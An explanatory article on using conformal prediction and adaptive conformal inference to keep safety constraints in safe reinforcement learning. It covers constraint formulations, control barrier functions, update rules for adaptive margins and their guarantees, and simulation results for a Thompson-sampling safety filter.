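# Conformal prediction for keeping constraints in safe reinforcement learning, and how adaptive thresholds affect sample efficiency

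## Safety constraints during learning, and what conformal prediction is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety specification that forbids the agent from entering certain states or taking certain actions. A constraint violation is a time step at which the agent does either, and the aim is to keep violations rare, preferably from the first trial.

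Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model's errors on past cases to build an error bar with a known chance of containing the true value. In safe reinforcement learning, the error bar serves as a safety margin, and the agent takes an action only if the predicted outcome is safe by at least that margin. Adaptive versions widen or narrow the margin as new errors come in. The two main alternatives are Lagrangian methods, which penalize the agent for constraint violations during training, and shields, which check each proposed action and block or replace the unsafe ones.

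### When the trials are real

A wheeled robot learning to cross a room might have to stay at least half a metre from a pillar. A collision in a simulator does no damage, but one on a real floor can. The robot's early attempts are close to random, and a standard algorithm learns to avoid the pillar mostly from runs in which the robot gets too close to it. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) point out in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* that random exploration can do irreversible damage to a robot before it has learned anything useful. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

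*Models Matter* (2026) reports experiments on 22 real insertion tasks with two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the worst setting, where the policy commanded forces directly and the experimenters had scaled those forces up, SAC damaged or destroyed 26 objects and PPO 31. The next setting up exceeded the experimenters' safety threshold, so they did not run it across the full benchmark.

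One option is to build a robot that can withstand rough treatment. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a legged research platform with large motors for its size and joints that cannot make it hit itself, but acknowledges that more complex robots could need far more effort. Another option is to train in simulation, but the policy may exploit inaccuracies in the simulator and then fail on the real machine. In many cases, the agent therefore still has to learn, or at least finish learning, on real hardware, and someone has to specify precisely how much danger is acceptable.

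### Three constraints that sound alike

The standard way to say it is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each state and action. The CMDP adds a cost function c and a limit d. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

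E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at time step t and the expectation runs over everything random in a run, including the starting state. Many authors also discount later costs. For the robot, the natural choice is a cost of 1 at every time step spent within half a metre of the pillar and 0 otherwise, so that d caps the average number of violations per run.

That is a limit on expected cumulative cost, but "safe" can mean other things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. Two others matter here. A per-step constraint caps the probability of a violation at each time step separately. A trajectory constraint, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint, caps the probability that a whole run contains any violation.

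People easily confuse these, but a robot can do well on one and badly on another. If a robot has a 1% chance of a violation at each step of a 300-step run, independently of the other steps, it averages three violations per run. Its chance of finishing a run without any is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a robot that is "99% safe" per step breaks its constraint in about 19 of every 20 runs. It can be compared with two other robots that also average three violations per run.

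| Behaviour over 300 steps | Expected violations per run | Highest chance of violation at any one step | Chance that a run contains a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random, 1% per step | 3 | 1% | about 95% |
| Fails in 1 run out of 100, and then for the whole run | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Cuts the same corner for 3 steps in every run | 3 | 100% | 100% |

All three satisfy the constraint of a CMDP with d = 3. With a per-step limit of 1%, the corner-cutter fails but the first and second robots both pass, although one of them almost never completes a clean run and the other nearly always does. The corner-cutter also illustrates a warning in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) that keeping the average violation rate over a run low is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

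A limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the chance of any violation during a run, but not the other way round. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. For a 0-or-1 cost, that sum is the expected number of violations. To keep violations to at most 5% of runs, one can therefore set d = 0.05, or spread the 5% over the steps and allow each a chance of 1 in 6,000. The bound is nearly exact for the robot that slips at random. It is far too loose for the robot that fails in one run out of a hundred, where it gives 300% for the chance of a bad run when the true chance is 1%. Mestres and colleagues likewise say that a suitable cost can imply the trajectory constraint, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

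The trajectory constraint also has a flaw. If it allows violations in some share of runs, an optimiser can lower its average cost by violating the constraint in those runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) demonstrates this over 1,000 simulated runs per environment. In the simplest environment, the standard controller's average cost was 16.38 in safe runs and 0.96 in unsafe ones. The paper's remedy is to optimise only the cost of runs that stay safe, which removes the benefit of violating the constraint.

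The type of constraint also tends to determine whether an agent is safe during training or only afterward. Wachi and colleagues sort the algorithms in their survey by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after the policy has converged. Methods based on cumulative cost usually fall in the second group. Among the surveyed algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected cumulative cost constraint, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Methods with that guarantee typically impose a condition at every time step. Conformal safety margins belong with these methods, which makes them awkward to compare with Lagrangian methods, because a low average cost is not the same as a low per-step violation rate.

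### The control barrier function

A per-step condition has to take effect before the danger is immediate, and many of the conformal methods achieve this with a control barrier function, a tool from control theory. This is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe states. For the robot, h can be its distance from the pillar minus half a metre. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, worked out the version for systems that move in discrete time steps. Each action must satisfy h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) · h(current state), where β is a fixed rate between 0 and 1 (usually written γ). If h starts at 1 metre and β is 0.2, h can fall no lower than 0.8 metres after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. As long as every action meets the condition, h after k steps is at least (1 − β)ᵏ times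 its starting value, so if it starts non-negative it stays non-negative and the robot stays safe. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, explain that the barrier condition slows the robot down well before the half-metre zone is within reach, whereas a plain rule against entering the zone takes effect only once it is. They also explain that a smaller β is safer, but if it is too small, there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

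All of this assumes that the controller can compute h at the next state, which a learning agent usually can't do. It has to predict the effects of its actions with a learned model, which has some error and often makes actions look safer than they are. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle filled with rice over a plate in 50 trials, using a learned model that received only camera images. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A safety check that relies on such predictions without correcting them will allow many spills, so it needs a reliable estimate of how wrong the model tends to be.

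### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction supplies that figure without assuming anything about the model. The general framework goes back to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and coauthors, and the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and coauthors. The steps below apply the procedure from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) to the robot.

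1. Split the recorded data in two. Use one part to fit a model that predicts the robot's distance from the pillar after its next action.
2. Run the fitted model on the other part, the calibration set, which holds n cases that played no role in the fitting. For each case compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the prediction missed. The usual choice is the absolute error |actual − predicted|.
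3. Choose a target rate α, the share of misses the user will accept. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

The interval then contains the actual outcome (coverage) with probability at least 1 − α. An outcome outside the interval is a miscoverage.

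With n = 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 8 centimetres. With n = 19 it gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error in the set, and a single outlier can set the margin for every later decision. With n = 18, q would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist, so the margin becomes infinite and no action passes any check. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a finite margin requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1).

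Zhou and colleagues turn the interval into a safety check by applying the same idea to the barrier condition. They score the error in the predicted slack, the amount by which an action clears the condition, and accept an action only if its predicted slack is at least q. Suppose the robot stands 70 centimetres from the pillar, so that h is 20 centimetres, and β is 0.5. The condition requires h to be at least 10 centimetres after the next action, which means a distance of at least 60 centimetres. An action with a predicted distance of 62 centimetres has a slack of 2, less than the 8-centimetre margin q, so the check rejects it. An action with a predicted distance of 69 centimetres has a slack of 9 and passes. Because its model is inaccurate, the robot approaches the pillar more slowly than it needs to.

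The margin in this example is the same everywhere in the room, which is crude. Conformal prediction allows almost any score, so the margin can vary by state. For instance, dividing the error by an estimate of the prediction's noise in each state gives wide margins on a slippery patch and narrow ones elsewhere. The guarantee holds for any such score, even with a terrible model, but a poor score or model makes the margins too wide to be useful.

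### Why it works, and the two conditions

The proof is simple for n = 99. Suppose there are no ties among the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case. If every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). It is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the 95 smallest of the 100, which has probability 95/100. For any n, the same count gives a probability of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1/(n + 1) above it. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, the robot or the shape of the error distribution.

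The conformal guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. Consecutive steps of a single run generally aren't exchangeable, since where the robot is now depends on where it just was. Learning makes the condition even harder to meet because every policy update changes which states the robot visits, which is why adaptive rules adjust α after each outcome.

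The other condition is that conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage on average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Intervals that always cover the larger group and never the smaller one have 90% coverage. Similarly, if the robot spends 95% of its time on open floor and 5% near the pillar, a margin that always holds on open floor and never near the pillar meets a 95% target, even though every miss happens where it can do harm. A designer would want coverage of at least 1 − α in each individual state, but no method can guarantee this in general without further assumptions. The designer can calibrate separately for the region near the pillar, but this requires enough data from there.

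The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so true coverage with any particular set can fall below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of true coverage when the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties. It is a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 95% target, a calibration set of 19 cases leaves about a 13.5% chance that true coverage is below 90%. With 99 cases, the chance drops to about 2.5%. They suggest that around 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, a number that is easy to collect for an image classifier but may be difficult for a robot.

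Even more calibration data is needed if the margin has to hold for a whole run rather than a single step. Spreading a 5% allowance over 300 steps leaves α = 1/6,000 for each step. A finite margin at that level takes at least 5,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, call this kind of step-by-step bound overly conservative. They score whole runs instead, in the simplest form by the largest error anywhere in the run. Each run then counts as one case, only the runs have to be exchangeable with one another, and 19 runs are enough for a finite margin at 5%. Those 19 runs still contain 5,700 steps, so the robot has to collect almost as much data, but the margin is tighter and the assumption is weaker.

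## How an adaptive threshold moves, and what it guarantees

Scoring whole runs still assumes that the runs are exchangeable, but a robot that is learning drives differently on its fortieth run than on its first. By then, a margin calibrated on the early runs may be needlessly wide, or too narrow because the robot now drives faster and closer to the pillar. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops the exchangeability assumption. Its method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), adjusts the margin after every outcome, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit (an outcome inside the predicted interval).

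In return, ACI gives a weaker guarantee. It controls only the share of misses over a long stretch, not the chance of coverage for each new case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as coverage on average over the stream of data. At any one step, the chance of a miss could be far above α.

### The update rule

ACI keeps the target rate α fixed and uses a working level α(t) in its place to choose the margin at step t. The user normally starts with α(1) = α. Each step then goes as follows.

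1. Set the margin q(t) from the past scores with the split conformal formula at level α(t).
2. Predict, act and observe the outcome. Let err(t) be 1 if the new score exceeds q(t), which is a miscoverage, and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the working level: α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

A miss lowers α(t) by γ(1 − α), where γ is a small positive step size, so the next margin is a higher quantile of past errors. A hit raises α(t) by γα. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. It therefore takes 19 hits to undo one miss, and α(t) holds steady only if one outcome in 20 is a miss.

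Suppose the robot keeps its 99 most recent prediction errors. At the start, its margin is the 95th smallest of them. One miss lowers α(t) to 0.0405 and raises the margin to the 96th smallest error. If the next three predictions also miss, the margin moves to the 97th smallest, the 98th and then the largest error on the list. The large errors from those misses also join the list, which pushes the margin up further.

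Gibbs and Candès compared ACI with a rule that held α(t) fixed on two forecasting problems, with a 90% coverage target. When they forecast stock-market volatility, ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would have if each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing. The fixed rule failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties arriving in order of time zone. The fixed rule's coverage dropped each time the zone changed, but ACI's did not. The forecasts in these problems didn't affect what happened next, whereas a robot's predictions do.

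### Why the average comes out right

The proof is short and uses no statistics. It first shows that α(t) stays close to the range from 0 to 1. If α(t) is below 0, the rule uses a quantile above 100%, which Gibbs and Candès define as infinite. No outcome can fall outside an infinite interval, so the step is a hit and α(t) rises. If α(t) is above 1, the interval is empty, so every outcome is a miss and α(t) falls. Each update moves α(t) by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

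Now add up the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate values of α(t) cancel, leaving

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ[αT − (err(1) + … + err(T))].

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

(err(1) + … + err(T))/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so

|average miscoverage − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

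This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary has picked to make the predictions fail.

The bound tightens as T grows. With α(1) = α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it is 0.96/(0.01T), or 96/T. Over one 300-step episode that is 0.32, which allows a miss rate anywhere from zero to 37% and is useless as a safety guarantee. Over 50 such episodes it is about 0.006, so the miss rate must be between 4.4% and 5.6%. To get this tighter bound, the robot has to carry α(t) over from one episode to the next. If it resets α(t) each time, the bound remains 0.32.

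The 0.32 bound overstates how far the miss rate can rise above the target, though, because it covers errors in both directions. Most of it comes from the possibility that α(t) ends up near 1, which happens when there are too few misses. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, bounds the excess misses separately. If α(t) starts at α and the margin is infinite whenever α(t) is zero or below, the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than α/γ + 1 − α, which is 5.95 with the same settings. A 300-step episode can therefore contain at most 20 misses, a rate just under 7%, which is about 0.02 above the target instead of 0.32.

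Those 20 misses can all come when the robot is near the pillar. If the model predicts well on open floor and 300 steps go by without a miss, α(t) rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the margin shrinks to the 80th smallest of the 99 errors. The robot then reaches the pillar with a narrow margin, which becomes infinite only after 21 misses in a row. The average miss rate over the whole run would still be within the bound.

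### Choosing the step size

A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the margin swing much more. At γ = 0.05 the bound is 20/T, or 0.067 over one episode, and the bound on the unsafe side allows at most 16 misses in 300 steps. But a single miss takes α(t) from 0.05 to 0.0025, which is too low for a finite margin with 99 errors, so the margin is infinite for three steps. At γ = 0.01 it would take five misses in a row to make the margin infinite.

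Gibbs and Candès also analyse a case in which the environment switches randomly between conditions, each with its own ideal working level. They bound the squared gap between α and the chance of a miss at a single step. The bound combines a term for the jitter of α(t), which grows with γ, and a term for how far α(t) lags behind the ideal level, which shrinks as γ grows. The best compromise is γ = √(2D), where D is the average distance the ideal level moves per step. If it moves by 0.0001 per step, γ should be about 0.014.

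Nobody knows D in advance, and for a robot that is still learning, it probably changes as the policy does. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments because it gave fairly stable paths that still adapted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes γ as data arrive, so the user doesn't have to guess how fast conditions will change.

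The choice of score also matters, because the adaptive rule has less to correct when the scores drift less. In the volatility problem, Gibbs and Candès first divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the typical size of the error rose and fell with the market. A larger γ only partly made up for this.

### When no action passes the check

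The proof relies on infinite margins to stop a run of misses. An infinite margin rules out every action a robot could take, so ACI maintains its coverage by certifying no action as safe. This is a more serious problem than in weather forecasting, where an infinite interval is useless but harmless. The robot still has to do something, even if that is standing still, so it needs a fallback policy to choose the action.

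A coverage guarantee limits constraint violations only when the robot takes an action that passed the safety check. Suppose an action passes when the predicted value of h at the next state is at least the margin. If h then turns out to be below zero, the prediction was wrong by more than the margin, which counts as a miss. The rate of such violations is therefore no higher than the miss rate. When no action passes, safety depends on the fallback policy.

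With 99 scores, the margin is infinite once α(t) drops below 0.01. In the example with γ = 0.01, the fifth miss in a row takes α(t) to 0.0025, and 15 steps pass before the margin is finite again. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) hand control to a learned policy that seeks the safest available action while the margin is infinite. They don't assume that this policy is safe, and they call the result a soft guarantee.

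Stopping is not always safe either. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, simulated a robot crossing a busy junction, using recorded paths of real pedestrians. One version used ACI to draw regions where each pedestrian might go and planned a path around them. After a bad prediction, even about somebody far away, the regions sometimes grew until no path was left. The robot then stopped, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The ACI version had a collision at all three step sizes they tried. The setup somewhat overstates the danger of stopping, since recorded pedestrians can't step around the robot, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway can also be hit.

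Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that ACI loses its guarantee under the obvious repair of capping the margin at some large finite value. If α(t) is below zero and the capped interval still misses the true value, α(t) keeps falling, and the proof no longer limits how far.

### Adjusting the margin or the decision directly

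Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the margin itself:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α),

where η is a step size in the units of the score. If η is 1 centimetre and α is 0.05, a miss widens the margin by 0.95 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.05. As long as all scores lie between −b and b, the average miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α. If the robot's predictions are never wrong by more than 50 centimetres, that is 51/T. The user doesn't need to know b to run the rule, only to compute the bound.

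Both rules kept coverage very close to 90% when forecasting Amazon's daily share price with large step sizes, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite intervals. The direct rule made much smaller corrections. But it can't jump to a value from a list of past errors, so a robot starting from a margin of zero would need at least nine misses to build up a margin of 8 centimetres. A finite margin can also block every action if it is larger than the slack of the best action available, so the robot still needs a fallback policy.

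The full method, conformal PID, is named after proportional-integral-derivative controllers, which react to past and expected errors as well as the current one. It adds two parts to the direct rule. The first, an integrator, adds a correction that grows with the accumulated excess of misses, and makes the long-run guarantee hold even for unbounded scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute this correction with a tangent function that goes to infinity when the excess is large enough, so infinite margins can return. The second part, called a scorecaster, is another model that predicts the next error from patterns in earlier ones. They warn that it makes results worse when the errors have no pattern to predict. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble forecast of COVID-19 deaths in California missed eight times with intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes. Conformal PID,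 whose scorecaster also had data from the other states, missed three times.

Lekeufack and colleagues go a step further and leave out the prediction interval. Their conformal decision theory adjusts a single number λ that sets how boldly the agent acts, such as a robot's top speed (this λ is not the multiplier of a Lagrangian method). The rule is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

where loss(t) is between 0 and 1 and ε is the average loss that the user accepts. A step with a loss above ε makes the next decision more cautious. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the working level, this is ACI.

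The proof again works by adding up the updates, but now something has to replace the infinite interval. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the decisions are "eventually safe": there is a setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Such a setting always exists for prediction intervals, because the interval can be made infinite. For a robot, whether one exists depends on the machine and its surroundings. A car may have one if it can brake within K steps, which may not be possible on black ice.

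With their method, the robot crossed the simulated junction in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three largest step sizes, compared with about 25 to 27 seconds with ACI. At the smallest step size, the method adapted too slowly and the robot had a collision. The method saved time mostly by ignoring bad predictions about pedestrians who were nowhere near the robot's path. The test used one scene from one dataset, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how much time it saves.

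### Near misses and crashes

ACI's update uses only err(t), so it makes the same correction whether the robot ends up slightly closer to the pillar than predicted or drives straight into it. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They give every state a cost c, which is 0 if the state is safe and otherwise rises with the severity of the violation, up to 1. In the update they then replace err(t) with

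L(t) = err(t) · (1 + βc(t)).

Here β is a user-chosen weight on severity, not the rate in the barrier condition. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary ACI.

In one of their experiments, α is 0.1, γ is 0.01 and β is 100. A harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.009, as in ACI. A miss that leads to a violation of cost 0.05 lowers it by 0.059, and the worst possible violation lowers it by 1.009. Each safe step raises it by only 0.001, so the margin would stay at its maximum for around 900 steps after the worst violation.

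The long-run average of L(t) is α, by the same telescoping argument. Every violation is a miss and every miss makes L(t) at least 1, so the long-run frequency of violations is at most α. Since L(t) is also at least βc(t), the long-run average cost is at most α/β. A designer can set α to the tolerable violation rate and then choose β so that α/β is the tolerable average cost. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, the long-run average cost is at most 0.001.

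Both limits depend on the assumption that, in every state the system can reach, some action has a predicted safety value at least as large as the maximum margin, which is an upper bound on the prediction error. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery policy, such as emergency braking for a car or hovering for a drone, makes this feasibility assumption true in practice. That is doubtful as it stands, because the assumption concerns what the learned model predicts, and a car with good brakes may still be in a state where no action has a high enough predicted safety value. The brakes may well keep the car safe in that state, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

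Wu and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated control problems: a Van der Pol oscillator, a pendulum, the MountainCar benchmark (a car in a valley) and a six-dimensional Lorenz system. The dynamics changed over time, and they chose a task objective that pulled the system toward the forbidden states. The controller planned 20 steps ahead with a learned model, carried out the first action and then planned again, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent. Each simulation ran for 10,000 steps, and the main comparison used 10 random seeds with α = 0.1. The cost-aware rule had fewer violations and a lower average cost than ACI and conformal PID on all four problems.

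They give more detail for MountainCar, from a single seed. In the table below, lower is better in the last three columns.

| Rule | Target α | Violations | Average violation cost | Task cost (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Conformal PID | 0.1 | 5.90% | 0.00341 | −2.05 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

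At α = 0.1, the cost-aware rule has about three-quarters fewer violations than ACI and about 7% worse task performance. Its average cost is also within the limit of 0.001. ACI's violation rate is well below 10% too, partly because the score is an absolute error, so a state that turns out safer than predicted can count as a miss.

In the last row, ordinary ACI with a stricter target of 0.01 has fewer violations, a lower violation cost and better task performance than the cost-aware rule at 0.1. So on this problem, most of the cost-aware rule's improvement at equal α could have come from targeting fewer misses. The cost-aware rule does let the designer limit cost directly, without searching for the α that achieves that limit. Testing whether weighting misses by severity gives a better trade-off than lowering α would require a comparison at matched violation rates over many seeds.

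### The price of a limit that holds at every step

All of these rules let the miss rate run above target for a while and make up for it later, which is too late for some uses. Liu studies a hard constraint, under which the number of misses after t steps may never exceed αt. At α = 0.05, this allows no misses in the first 19 steps, one by step 20 and two by step 40. Even a perfect forecaster with exactly a 5% chance of a miss at each step would have only a 38% chance of getting through the first 19 steps without a miss.

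The constraint is easy to enforce. A guard can return the full interval, which covers every possible outcome, whenever one more miss would break the quota. Liu's question is how much wider the intervals have to be as a result. The benchmark is a forecaster that knows the distribution of the scores and uses the smallest intervals that miss at rate α, with no quota to respect. The price is the total extra width over T steps. Liu's main theorem gives the lowest price that any method can achieve, and it depends on when one measures:

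- At a single end time known in advance, the expected extra width grows like log T.
- If the expected extra width has to stay low at every time up to T, its largest value grows like T^(1/3).
- If one picks out the worst moment of each run afterwards and averages over runs, the extra width grows like √T.

The theorem assumes independent data from one fixed distribution and an interval size that is bounded, varies smoothly with the miss rate, and curves upward around α. No method can beat these rates, even given the exact distribution, and Liu gives methods that reach them without it. All three rates grow more slowly than T, so the extra width per step shrinks toward zero. But with a fixed γ, ACI's extra width eventually grows in proportion to T, even given the exact score distribution, because α(t) keeps moving up and down around its target.

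Liu also ran ACI on California house prices with α = 0.1, using two prediction models and 160 runs of 5,160 predictions for each. Without the guard, ACI ended close to a 10% miss rate but exceeded the quota at some point in every run, by up to 12 misses. The guard prevented every breach and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average for one model and 4.1% longer for the other. The guarded rule returned the full interval in about 1.7% of predictions. This is a minor drawback for house prices, where the full interval is merely uninformative, but a robot would have to use the fallback policy at each of those steps. With a 5% target, it would also have to use the fallback policy for all of the first 19 steps.

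## The case for calibrated safety margins during learning

A learning robot needs a safety margin most in its first few episodes, when its model is at its worst and nobody knows how bad it is. Older methods get around this by assuming what the errors look like. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the barrier condition by a margin of

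Lσ√(2n ln(Kn/δ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the robot's motion, n is the number of state variables, K is the number of steps in an episode, and L is the fastest rate at which h can change with the state. If the robot knows its dynamics, the chance of any violation during the episode is at most δ. But the designer has to know σ, the noise has to be Gaussian (bell-shaped), and the margin covers only the noise. To handle errors in a learned model, Luo and colleagues also assume that data collected in advance determine the model to within a small error. Even then, h can fall slightly below zero.

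Zhou and colleagues instead measure the errors by scoring the gap between predicted and actual slack after each step. That gap includes both the noise and the model's mistakes, regardless of the noise distribution or the type of model. The designer doesn't have to specify σ, and the model doesn't have to estimate its own uncertainty. Many neural networks can't produce such estimates, and approximations that need little compute are often poor.

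The same three researchers had already scored the barrier condition itself in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024). The alternative is to score the error in the predicted state and multiply it by the greatest sensitivity of the barrier condition to the state. That product is only an upper bound on the error in the barrier condition, which can be much smaller. For example, an error that shifts the robot's predicted position sideways past an obstacle barely changes its predicted distance from the obstacle.

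### One episode of the algorithm

The robot starts with a rough physics model, which might have the wrong mass for a pendulum or leave out the wind, and learns only the model's error. After each step, it subtracts the model's prediction from the actual next state to get a noisy observation of that error.

The method fits a weighted sum of P fixed functions, called features, to the observations. It finds the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The features are sine and cosine waves that approximate a Gaussian process, a flexible model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. A standard Gaussian process is equivalent to a regression on infinitely many waves, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Using a finite set of waves takes much less computation.

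Drawing the frequencies at random is one way to get a finite set, known as random Fourier features. Mutný and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, instead place the frequencies on a grid, using a standard rule for numerical integration. The approximation error of these quadrature Fourier features falls exponentially as their number grows, while that of random features falls only with the square root of their number. Mutný and Krause also show an example in which random features fail to reproduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty but a smaller set of quadrature features succeeds. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For two inputs, a 10-by-10 grid with a sine and a cosine at each point has 200 features, but the same spacing for five inputs would take 200,000.

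At the start of each episode, the robot draws a set of model weights at random from a normal distribution centred on the best fit. The distribution is wide in directions where the weights are still uncertain given the data. The robot then plans the whole episode as if the drawn model were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads the robot to explore, because when the drawn model happens to be optimistic about an unfamiliar region, the robot goes there and learns whether the model was right. Zhou and colleagues base this part on LC³, an algorithm from *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020).

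The planner uses model predictive path integral control. At each step it simulates many random control sequences in the sampled model, averages them with more weight on those that perform better, and proposes the first control of the averaged sequence. The planner does not account for safety, so the proposed control goes to a filter.

Suppose h is 0.10 and the barrier condition allows it to shrink by at most half, so the next h must be at least 0.05. The model predicts that the proposed control will bring h to 0.07, which is 0.02 above the minimum. If the margin q is 0.015, the filter accepts the control. If q is 0.03, the filter rejects it and substitutes the nearest control (by squared difference) for which the model predicts an h of at least 0.08. In one of the paper's simulations, the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.6 and h is the squared distance from its centre minus 0.36. The robot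 in this example would start 0.078 from the disc's edge. The rejected control would have brought it to 0.056 from the edge, and the replacement brings it to 0.063.

After the step, the robot adds the new error to its list of scores, and ACI raises or lowers the working level. After the episode, the robot refits the model to all the data so far.

The robot needs a set of safe data before the first episode, because without it the initial guess about the unknown dynamics could be arbitrarily bad. It also needs a control within the motors' limits that passes the check. Luo and colleagues note that such a control may not exist if the robot is already at the edge of the safe set, and Zhou and colleagues' algorithm has no fallback policy for this case.

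### Results in simulation

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with α = 0.05. One was a mobile robot that had to get past the disc to a goal while an unknown drift pushed it. The other was a pendulum with a limit on its angle and speed, and the rough model of it overstated its mass and length by 20%. They ran each learning process 10 times, with 50 episodes per run, and recorded the smallest h across all training episodes.

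| Model of the unknown dynamics | Smallest h, mobile robot | Smallest h, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.34 ± 0.1 |
| Random Fourier features | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.017 ± 0.007 |
| Quadrature Fourier features | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |

Minimum h stayed above zero with all three models, which supports the claim that the margin works with any model. The mobile robot stayed safe even when it came within 0.0075 of the disc (h = 0.009), which is less than the 0.01 that noise alone typically moved it per step in each direction.

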